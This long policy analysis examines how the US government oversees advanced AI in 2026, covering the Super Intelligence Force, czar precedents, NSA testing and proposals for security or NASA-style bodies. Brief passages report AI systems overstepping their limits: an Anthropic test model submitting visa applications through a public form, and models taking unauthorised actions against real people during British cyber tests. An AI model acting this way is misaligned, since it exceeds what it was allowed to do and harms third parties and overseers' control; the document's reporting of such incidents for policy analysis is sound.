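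Sacks's investments caused a long dispute. A criminal statute bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters where they have a financial interest (Curi, 2026, *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble*). Sacks sold some of his holdings, and the White House counsel granted him waivers for the rest, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article, saying that he had followed the ethics rules and that selling had cost him money. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether he had worked more than the 130 days allowed.

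It is hard to show that Sacks's investments changed any decision, since he had favoured light regulation before he took the job. The waivers are a better target for criticism, because the lawyer who decided that his remaining stakes did not matter worked for the same president as Sacks. An official in a Senate-confirmed post would have had to file a public financial disclosure, and senators usually insist that nominees sell conflicting holdings. The part-time category exists to attract people who would refuse those terms, and many people who know the AI industry well have money in it. Curi reported in September 2026 that such holdings might lead Trump to prefer candidates already in government and could rule out anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI.

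Nobody took the title of AI czar for six months after Sacks left. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who shared his views, continued his work for a time but had also left by September. Meanwhile, policy changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June executive order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn away from the relative freedom companies had before. Sacks's departure may not explain the turn, because he kept talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation. If anything, this suggests that his influence came more from his relationship with the president than from the post.

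### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, two weeks after suggesting an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect the public. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies, among the groups the force will consult.

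Clayton chairs it. Three other officials lead it with him:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. Clayton and his three colleagues all run large organisations, so the second AI czar works part-time, as the first did.

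The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this gave it 120 days to report, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. The report must set out the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for.

At the same meeting, the leaders commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". When Trump re-established the council in January 2025, he made Sacks one of its two chairs.

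Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the September accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to a White House account, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

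That omission fits the task force's instructions. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the task force would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor said Trump's orders were that innovation must not run into a bottleneck. The task force could still recommend a regulator, but it would first have to persuade Trump, who has told it to avoid bottlenecks.

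It would also have to persuade its own members. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael worry that slower development or new rules would reduce competition among the leading companies. So Clayton has to find a position acceptable to both Bessent, who outranks most of his colleagues, and a deputy who distrusts regulation but is building the reporting system. He cannot overrule Bessent, and Wiles is one of the two people he reports to. But a recommendation that all of them accepted would be more likely to survive inside the administration than one from an outside commission.

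Kupor has suggested that the task force might end by dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. He also argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that people in Washington gave Clayton mostly positive early reviews, and that the task force was focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly.

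Officials mention securities law more than any other part of current law. Kupor and others think that when outside auditors report directly to a company's board, the legal consequences can rival those of government oversight. They are partly right, especially about companies that sell shares to the public, because investors can sue a company whose directors knew of a serious danger and misled them about it. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, knows this field well. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so a company might comply fully even if it released a model it had plainly told investors was dangerous.

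By early December the task force had published no interim findings.

### A mandate without a penalty

The task force took its first action before it had a charter. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, all but one in August. The department had processed none. The following day the task force declared that AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

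Clayton and his colleagues then warned companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". But the details were still unsettled five weeks after the declaration. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that, at the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. A company that wanted to comply in October would have struggled to find out which incidents it had to report and how soon.

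At the November meeting, the task force also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Congress passed a law giving companies such protection before the year 2000. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about threats, was due to expire in December. The task force can only recommend an extension.

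Companies may well report incidents anyway, because the government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. Anthropic had particular reason to cooperate after its very public fight with Michael earlier in the year. Such pressure can work, so the objection that a czar can "convene but not compel" is too simple. But it is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because it falls most heavily on companies that are out of favour and gives them no clear rule to follow or ruling to appeal.

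### Coordinators whom Congress created

Congress has several times turned a coordinator's role into a permanent office with a Senate-confirmed head. Three of these offices show what a statute can add.

| Coordinator | Basis | Power over agencies' budgets | Power to order a private company to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and crypto adviser (Sacks) | President's appointment | None | None |
| Chair of the Super Intelligence Force (Clayton) | President's appointment | None | None |
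| Drug-control director | Statute, 1988 | Reviews drug budgets and can refuse to certify them | None |
| Director of national intelligence | Statute, 2004 | Assembles the intelligence budget and can move limited sums | None |
| National cyber director | Statute, 2021 | Reviews cybersecurity spending and advises the budget office | None |

The drug-control director has the strongest budget power for the size of the office. Agencies send the director their planned spending on drug programmes before it goes to the White House budget office. If the director finds a plan inadequate, he or she can say in writing what is missing, and the law requires the agency to include it in its request. A White House adviser without that statutory power could only ask for the change. Barry McCaffrey used the power against the Pentagon in 1997, seeking about $141 million more for drug control. The defense secretary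 resisted, and McCaffrey got part of the money.

The wider record is less impressive. GAO reported in 2013 that the government had not made progress towards most of the goals in its 2010 drug strategy. It also found that 59 of 76 federal programmes to prevent or treat drug abuse overlapped with at least one other, a kind of problem a coordinator is meant to fix. In 2019 GAO reported that the office had issued no national strategy for 2017 or 2018, although the law required one. That is harder to excuse than the failure to reduce drug use, which proves little about the office because drug use depends on much besides federal budgets.

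A president who has no use for an office can shrink it even if a statute created it. Clinton cut the drug office's staff from 146 to 25 in 1993. But the office still existed, so he could rebuild it without a new law when drug policy became a priority again a few years later.

Clayton's main job, director of national intelligence, was itself created to improve weak coordination. After the attacks of September 2001, investigators found that intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew, and Congress created the post to lead them. The director prepares the budget for national intelligence and can move money between agencies with the budget office's approval. Unless the department concerned agrees, these transfers must stay below $150 million and 5 per cent of its intelligence funds in any year. The same law bars the director from overriding the legal responsibilities of cabinet secretaries.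 This is a major constraint because most of the intelligence agencies belong to the Pentagon and other departments.

Dennis Blair, the third director of national intelligence, found that the title could carry little authority. In 2009 he tried to choose the senior American intelligence representative in some foreign capitals, a role that by custom went to the CIA's station chief. Leon Panetta, the CIA's head and nominally Blair's subordinate, told his staff to ignore the instruction. The White House sided with Panetta, and Blair resigned the next year. His successor, James Clapper, had the same powers but lasted more than six years. Clapper's long experience in intelligence and good relations with the Pentagon probably explain much of the difference.

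The national cyber director is the most useful precedent for AI because cybersecurity is so closely related. Obama created a White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2009, without a statute. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, abolished the post. GAO's *Cybersecurity: Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed* (2020) found that it was no longer clear who was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. It suggested that Congress consider creating a leadership position by law, and within months Congress created the national cyber director.

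The new office had a slow start. Chris Inglis became the first director in the summer of 2021, but Congress gave his office no substantial budget until that November, when an infrastructure law provided $21 million. In 2024 GAO found that the office's national strategy lacked good measures of results and estimates of cost. But the office was still in place in the spring of 2026, when Sacks had left and there was no AI czar. Curi notes that Cairncross played a role in how the administration handled the release that spring of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability.

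### What makes a czar effective

These histories suggest that control over money is the most useful power over other agencies. McCaffrey could make the Pentagon reopen its budget request, and Koskinen could draw on the budget office's quarterly reports. Neither AI czar has had such power.

A coordinator who has to deal with companies needs an existing law to act under. Kenneth Feinberg, whom the press called the "pay czar", had one. In 2009 Congress restricted pay at companies that had taken bailout money in the financial crisis, and the Treasury gave Feinberg authority over pay at seven of them. He cut cash pay for their top employees by about 90%. The companies complied because a statute and a Treasury rule backed his decisions. The Super Intelligence Force has some access to such power through Ferguson, whose commission can demand documents from companies and sue them for unfair or deceptive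 practices. But that power belongs to the commission and does not include approving or blocking a model on safety grounds.

Political scientists disagree about whether czars are worth having. Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, in *Czars in the White House* (2015), treat them as an ordinary management tool for coordinating policy and showing the public that the president takes a problem seriously. Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell, in *The President's Czars* (2012), argue that presidents use them to avoid Senate confirmation and congressional scrutiny. James Pfiffner, a presidency scholar at George Mason University, told a Senate committee in 2009 that White House advisers can help with coordination but confuse the chain of command when they come between the president and the cabinet.

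The wish to be seen acting was one motive for appointing a czar in 2026. Before Trump chose Clayton, Curi's sources expected the new czar to be an experienced surrogate who could lead a rebranding of AI. This is less of an objection to the appointment than it may seem. Public attention also gives a czar some influence, as Koskinen showed, because agency heads dislike appearing at the bottom of a published list.

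A czar would therefore be useful for settling disputes within government, but not disputes with companies. A coordinator with the president's support can get departments to agree on one testing process, or stop two agencies from giving a company conflicting instructions. But an unwilling company could still refuse to hand over an unreleased model, as it can today. Adding a budget certification power like the drug director's would strengthen the czar's position within government without adding any power over companies.

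### A council under the vice president

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt of Google, proposed a more permanent version of the czar. In its final report in March 2021, it called for a Technology Competitiveness Council that the vice president would chair and a new assistant to the president would manage day to day. According to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership*, the council would fill gaps between existing White House bodies such as the National Security Council.

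Putting the vice president in charge deals with the problem of rank, because the vice president outranks every cabinet secretary and is the only senior colleague the president cannot dismiss. The full-time assistant would deal with the problem of attention, which neither Sacks's part-time post nor Clayton's double job does.

President Biden never set up the council. If he had, it might still have lapsed, as the National Space Council did. Congress provided for that council in a 1988 law, also with the vice president as chair, but it went dormant in 1993 and stayed dormant until Trump revived it in 2017.

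AI already has a little-known federal coordinating office, created by statute. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 (House Science Committee, 2026), placed it inside the Office of Science and Technology Policy to coordinate federal AI research. The office has no power over other agencies' budgets. When Trump wanted someone to take charge of AI in 2026, he set up a task force instead of using this office.

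### Could a temporary czar prepare a permanent body?

Supporters of a czar can concede most of these weaknesses and still defend the appointment as a first step. A czar can find out within months which agencies have which powers, where the gaps are and who will resist. Congress could then use that information to design a better regulator.

The Department of Homeland Security began roughly this way. Tom Ridge, who ran George W. Bush's homeland security office, proposed combining several border agencies, but the departments that owned them objected and he had no power to overrule them. The failure of his plan was useful evidence for a larger change. By the spring of 2002 the White House had concluded that coordination was not enough, and a small group of aides secretly drafted a plan for a new department. Congress passed it that November, and Ridge became the first secretary. Moving so quickly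 was risky, however. The law merged 22 agencies, and GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003.

Something similar may happen with AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory body, and then to assess whether it needs executive or legislative backing to give the government enforcement powers. Clayton oversaw such a body when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows that its rules carry weight partly because a government regulator backs it.

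Ridge's office led to a department because Bush changed his mind and Congress was frightened enough to act. Trump has told his task force to avoid overregulation, and Kupor has argued against writing fixed rules into law. A task force can also give Congress a reason to wait. Clayton's most useful legacy would probably be a finished reporting standard, with deadlines and definitions that companies have tried out. Lawmakers could copy it into a bill and add the penalties that the October mandate lacks.

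## A national-security body

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also runs the president's AI task force. Some people would go further and make the security agencies permanently responsible for overseeing advanced AI. They think the gravest risks are cyberattacks, biological weapons, theft of American models and rivalry with China, and security agencies already work on all of these.

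The best argument for a national-security body is that testing AI models for some dangers requires secret knowledge. If a tester asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon and gets ten pages of physics, only someone who knows how such weapons work can tell whether the answer is correct, and American law makes much of that knowledge secret. So in 2024 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, to test what nuclear-weapons information its model Claude could provide.

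The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, knows a great deal about how Chinese and Russian hackers work, so its staff can judge whether an AI model would make those hackers more dangerous. It also has secure buildings for testing models. Commerce Department officials can get security clearances, but they would still see only what the intelligence agencies chose to share.

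Theft is hard for companies to deal with alone. A company can encrypt its models and guard its data centres, but it will struggle to discover that a foreign spy service has recruited one of its engineers, which an intelligence agency has a better chance of detecting.

People who want a "national-security body" may have any of three institutions in mind, and these would do very different work.

| Body | What it would do | Does it need an act of Congress? | Position in early December 2026 |
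|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council staff | Get agencies to agree on policy and take disputes to the president | No | Clayton's task force does this work instead |
| An existing agency, such as the NSA | Test models in classified facilities | Not for voluntary tests; yes for a general power to compel companies | The NSA's director decides which models qualify for voluntary review |
| A new armed service, the "AI Force" | Trump never specified | Yes | Trump announced it in September, then set up a task force |

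### The National Security Council

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in the National Security Act of 1947 to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. Its members include the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the Treasury. The law gives the council no power over companies.

The National Security Council does most of its work in committees, which presidents have arranged in roughly the same way since 1989. Officials from the departments concerned first study a problem together. The departments' second-ranking officials then narrow the options, and the cabinet secretaries meet as the Principals Committee. If the secretaries still disagree, the president decides. The national security adviser's staff organise the meetings, write the papers and check that departments carry out the decision.

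The government already uses this kind of process to decide what to do about previously unknown software flaws. An agency that discovers a flaw can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it, or keep it secret and use it to hack foreign targets. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and the Treasury, weigh the two options, and a member of the NSC staff directs the process. A similar board could decide what to do about an AI model that finds many such flaws. But another agency would have to test the model, and the board could act against the model's developer only through a department with the legal power to do so.

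The Iran-Contra affair is the standard warning against letting the NSC staff also run the tests and deal with the companies. In 1985 and 1986, members of the NSC staff helped run secret sales of American missiles to Iran, hoping that Iran would get hostages in Lebanon released. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, sent some of the profits to the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from giving the Contras military aid, but North's defenders argued that the ban did not cover the NSC staff.

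In February 1987, a commission that President Reagan had appointed under John Tower, a former senator, found that the NSC staff had bypassed the policy process they were supposed to manage. The secretaries of state and defense had opposed the arms sales to Iran, and the staff did not tell them about much of what followed. The commission recommended that the staff stay out of operations, and Reagan then barred them from running covert ones.

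The staff would face the same problem if they tested a model and negotiated its release, because they could hardly give the president a detached account of a deal they had made themselves. There are also too few of them for the job. Congress caps the council's policy staff at 200, and in May 2025 the Trump administration put more than 100 NSC staff on leave.

Even supporters of a security-led approach tend to want someone other than the NSC to run the work. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President* called for an all-out effort to beat China to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Under its plan, the NSC would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AI systems and to protect American ones. A general supervised by the president's AI czar would run the project itself, a computing cluster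 on a military base.

### What the 2024 and 2026 memoranda changed

President Biden tried to combine a civilian tester with secret expertise. His national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the work like this:

- The AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department became the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. Within 180 days it was to seek tests of at least two frontier models for national-security risks before their release.
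- The NSA was to develop fast classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.
- The Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological weapons.
- The chief AI officers of the Pentagon and of the office of the director of national intelligence would lead a group to coordinate how security agencies used AI themselves.

A companion document prohibited some uses of AI by the security agencies, such as taking humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

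In November 2024 the institute set up a task force with officials from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to test models together. The task force is a good answer to the argument about secret knowledge, because it suggests that a civilian tester can borrow the experts it needs. But Biden left office two months later, so there was little time to see how well the arrangement worked.

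Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about getting the newest models to the military and intelligence agencies "without delay". It is addressed to fifteen senior officials, but not the commerce secretary. It gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

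The NSA and several departments must offer to help willing companies guard against theft. They can share intelligence about threats, help to vet employees and improve the security of data centres. A regulator in Commerce could not easily do this work, which may be the most useful part of the memorandum for AI safety.

The memorandum also bars any company from keeping the ability to switch off or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

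The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare held almost the opposite view, that policy had become more cautious. The memorandum gives some support to both views, because it replaces Biden's memorandum and guidance but requires the security agencies' AI to be reliable and controllable. That requirement applies only to the AI those agencies use. What OpenAI or Google releases to everyone else is the subject of the executive order that Trump had signed three days earlier.

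### The NSA as tester

In early May 2026 the White House was considering the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence to lead the review of new models, according to a New York Times report summarised in *White House explores oversight rules for new AI models* (Çıtak, 2026). Officials also discussed reviving the Commerce Department's testing centre.

The agencies then fought over the job, in what The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes as a "knife fight" between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and officials who wanted little regulation. Commerce's centre announced new testing agreements with companies but was told to take the announcement down, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Under a leaked draft of the executive order, the NSA would have run classified evaluations, and civilian offices would have helped define which models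 needed them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* objected to this choice of "spies, not scientists".

Trump dropped that draft. The order he signed in June instead lets the NSA's director decide which models score high enough on the classified benchmark of hacking ability to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then submit those models for the voluntary 30-day review. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

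The signed order added the commerce secretary to the consultations, after the May draft had left him out, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. But the order does not mention the Commerce Department's testing centre.

The security agencies also share oversight with other parts of government. The Treasury leads the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise only advise it. The NSA does not review models alone either. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a mixture of administration officials would do so. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top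 official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted the agency to have access to all models. The agency was taking a key part in the voluntary programme, DiMolfetta reported, though the deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

Congress has dealt with a similar dispute before. In 1984 Reagan put the NSA's director in charge of computer security across the government, including civilian computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. Two years later his national security adviser, John Poindexter, widened the definition of "sensitive" so far that companies feared it would reach their own databases. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the laboratory now called NIST responsible for the security of unclassified federal computers and gave the NSA an advisory role. The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models qualify, with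 advice from NIST's director on the process.

The 1987 law does not forbid this, because it concerned the government's own computers. But it shows that a Congress worried about foreign spies could still prefer a civilian agency that could call on the NSA's experts when needed.

### From an "AI Force" to a task force

On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the armed service he had signed into law in his first term. He gave few details of what it would do, how much it would cost or where in the government it would sit, according to *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026). He wrote that the government would look for "BAD" uses of AI through the existing criminal and civil justice system, which sounds like work for the Justice Department rather than a new force.

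The lack of detail encouraged lobbying. *Trump Announces New "AI Force"* (Klippenstein, 2026) described companies and experts competing almost immediately to tell Trump what he had meant.

ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) noted that a new branch of the armed forces would require Congress to act, as the Space Force did. Trump told the Pentagon to start planning the Space Force in June 2018, and he signed the law creating it in December 2019. Congress placed the service inside the Department of the Air Force, gave it a chief, set out its functions and allowed personnel to transfer from the Air Force. About 16,000 military and civilian staff of an existing space command moved across at the start. No comparable AI command exists, so an AI Force would have to recruit many of its experts from companies that pay far more than the military.

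The comparison with space also weakens the case for the proposal as a form of oversight. The Space Force operates satellites and trains people for war, but the Federal Aviation Administration licenses SpaceX's rockets. A federal law also bars the armed services from enforcing domestic law in most circumstances, so Congress would have to make an exception before soldiers could inspect an AI company without its consent.

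In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of existing officials. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have. The simplest explanation for the change from a seventh armed service to a task force is that the president could set up a task force the same day, while Congress might have taken more than a year to create an armed service.

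### Gladstone AI's plan for a secured national project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris made the security case most fully in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier studied AI risk for the State Department. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers at the leading companies, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers who know how to break into buildings.

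They start from the belief that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, an American breakthrough may reach China within weeks, and speeding up American research also speeds up China's. In their worst case, Chinese agents wait until an American company is close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), copy its work and then quietly sabotage the original.

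The government might therefore have to back a national project. Its main elements would be:

- A new, very large data centre with security built in from the start. Many components of existing centres come from China and could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage.
- Much stricter protection against spies among the staff, as well as against hackers.
- Research on controlling the AI, whose results would influence which abilities the project developed and when.
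- Operations to disrupt rival projects abroad.
- A chain of command, similar to the one for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use a superintelligence unchecked.
- A route for passing the technology's economic benefits to ordinary Americans later.

The plan treats security and safety as parts of the same problem, which many proposals do not. It also acknowledges that superintelligence may be uncontrollable. But the claim that spies have penetrated every company goes further than the public evidence. The report cites real cases that show China is trying hard, such as a Google engineer who stole trade secrets and hackers who targeted OpenAI's employees. Much of the other evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and Gladstone has blacked out some passages, so outsiders cannot judge how common successful theft is.

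The report also contains evidence for a less drastic remedy. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company neglected security because it would fall behind if it spent more, and because it expected only mild punishment from the government. A binding security standard for every frontier company would address both reasons. The Harrises themselves had proposed a new federal regulator in a report the year before. A standard might not stop a determined intelligence service, but it would be much quicker to introduce than a project whose supply chains, by the Harrises' own account, would take years to move to the United States.

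A national project would also need its own oversight, because the government would be both building the most dangerous system in the country and deciding whether it was safe. It would also have strong reasons to keep both secret.

### Does secrecy hide mistakes?

The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 shows how this can go wrong. The White House finished it on time but did not publish it. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials presented it to selected companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely on memory. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national-security risks. People briefed on it told reporters that it does not clearly define either, and one of Axios's sources summarised the definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

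People with very different politics criticized this. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill for a regulator in Commerce, told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework.

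By then, civilian testing had reportedly become more secretive too. In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

The NSA's history shows why outside checks matter. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen in with a court order. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher in secret. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could bypass the police access while keeping the encryption. The government's experts had missed this or thought it unimportant.

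Defenders of the agency can answer with an example from the 1970s, when the NSA helped change the design of a public encryption standard without explaining why. Many academics suspected sabotage. Around 1990, two academics published a powerful new method of attack and found that the standard resisted it unusually well, because its designers had known about the method when they designed it. So experts working in secret can be years ahead of public ones. They also have a good reason not to publish the questions in a weapons test, since the questions alone could help someone build the weapon.

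That justifies secret test questions, but not a secret definition of which models need testing or a ban on publishing any results. Britain's AI Security Institute works on the same dangers and publishes a good deal. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, after it had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. An American tester working inside a classified programme might never have to tell anyone about a similar incident.

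The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes a modest change in which nonprofit research centres that work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models first and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from developers. But they depend on Defense Department funding, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from the Pentagon.

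### Fraud, jobs and other civil harms

A security agency will naturally look for security threats. The June order is even narrower than its name suggests, because its benchmark measures only hacking ability. It omits even biological weapons, one of the main reasons for involving security agencies. The ability to imitate relatives' voices well enough to defraud thousands of pensioners would not qualify a model for review.

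The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department already punish fraud, though the FTC usually acts after people have lost money. Officials who see a model weeks before its release could warn of fraud earlier, but those at a security agency would have little reason to look for it.

The objection is much weaker for job losses. Laboratory tests of a model can't show how many people will lose their jobs, whether a regulator or a national-security body runs them. Unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes are matters for Congress wherever AI oversight is housed.

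The framework excludes openly released models, as Nolan reported, which leaves a gap in security oversight. These models include the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The government can test those anyway, as it did with DeepSeek's, and under the June memorandum the director of national intelligence must make foreign AI a priority. But an American company could release a model's weights publicly without seeking even a voluntary review.

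### Speed and safety

Security officials who believe they are in a race may be reluctant to slow their own side down. The June memorandum opens with the complaint that earlier administrations had "hampered the pace of AI adoption". Harris and Harris want control research to influence what a national project builds, but they also say that the need for caution competes with "an imperative for speed". An agency that expects to use a new model against China would find it awkward to recommend delaying it.

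A national-security body may also value the ability that makes a model dangerous. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because it was useful for spying. It warned Microsoft only after learning that its tool for exploiting the flaw had been stolen. Hackers published the tool in April 2017. Many users had still not installed Microsoft's repair a month later, when the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The case also weakens the assumption that security agencies can be trusted to prevent theft.

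However, some military organisations are extremely careful. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s without a meltdown, although it had strong reasons to build submarines quickly during the Cold War. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for three decades, personally interviewed its officers and was notorious for rejecting shoddy work. His successors normally serve for eight years and answer to the Energy Department as well as the Navy, so an admiral who wants a submarine back at sea cannot simply replace them.

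The NSA's testers have no such protection. The agency's director also runs its spying and has traditionally led Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyberattacks. A security agency could judge dangerous models well if its testers had fixed terms and reported to someone outside the agency. The president could order the outside reporting immediately, but fixed terms that the next president could not cancel would need a statute.

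## A civilian agency modelled on NASA

A civilian agency modelled on NASA would test models and study how to make them safe. NASA publishes most of its research, and an agency like it could do more of this work in public than the National Security Agency could.

### Who has proposed a NASA for AI

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI bills in Congress would create a civilian agency modelled on NASA, and no senior official appears to have called for one. In September, President Trump chose the Space Force as a model rather than NASA. Sunstein opened his proposal for an AI commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, all of them regulators.

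The most literal proposal for a NASA-style agency, published in The American Prospect (2018), called for a civilian agency to "do for information technology and computer networks what NASA does" for aeronautics and space. The agency would have brought federal research on digital technology into one organisation with its own budget, partly because the government had too few digital experts. It would have funded technology but had no role in overseeing companies.

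Later comparisons were looser. In 2023 Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who led Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called for a public-sector "moonshot" in a newspaper essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Why the US Needs a Moonshot Mentality for AI*. In November 2025 Trump announced the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. According to Scientific American, his order compared the AI race with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. TechRadar's *The Trump Administration just launched its own plan for global AI dominance* likened the same programme to the founding of NASA. Neither comparison had much to do with oversight. Scientific American reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later told Congress the aim was to support AI in research at government science agencies.

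Two proposals are more detailed. One is an essay that models AI development on the Apollo programme, and the other is a plan for a government-funded AI laboratory.

### Apollo or Manhattan?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, who had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, proposed the Apollo programme as a better precedent.

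The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost roughly 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology had many uses. Chessen and Martell expect AI to be useful in thousands of ways, so they think a country gains most by spreading it through the economy. They also fear that a secret project would concentrate power and lose the public's trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with bombs helped turn the public against it.

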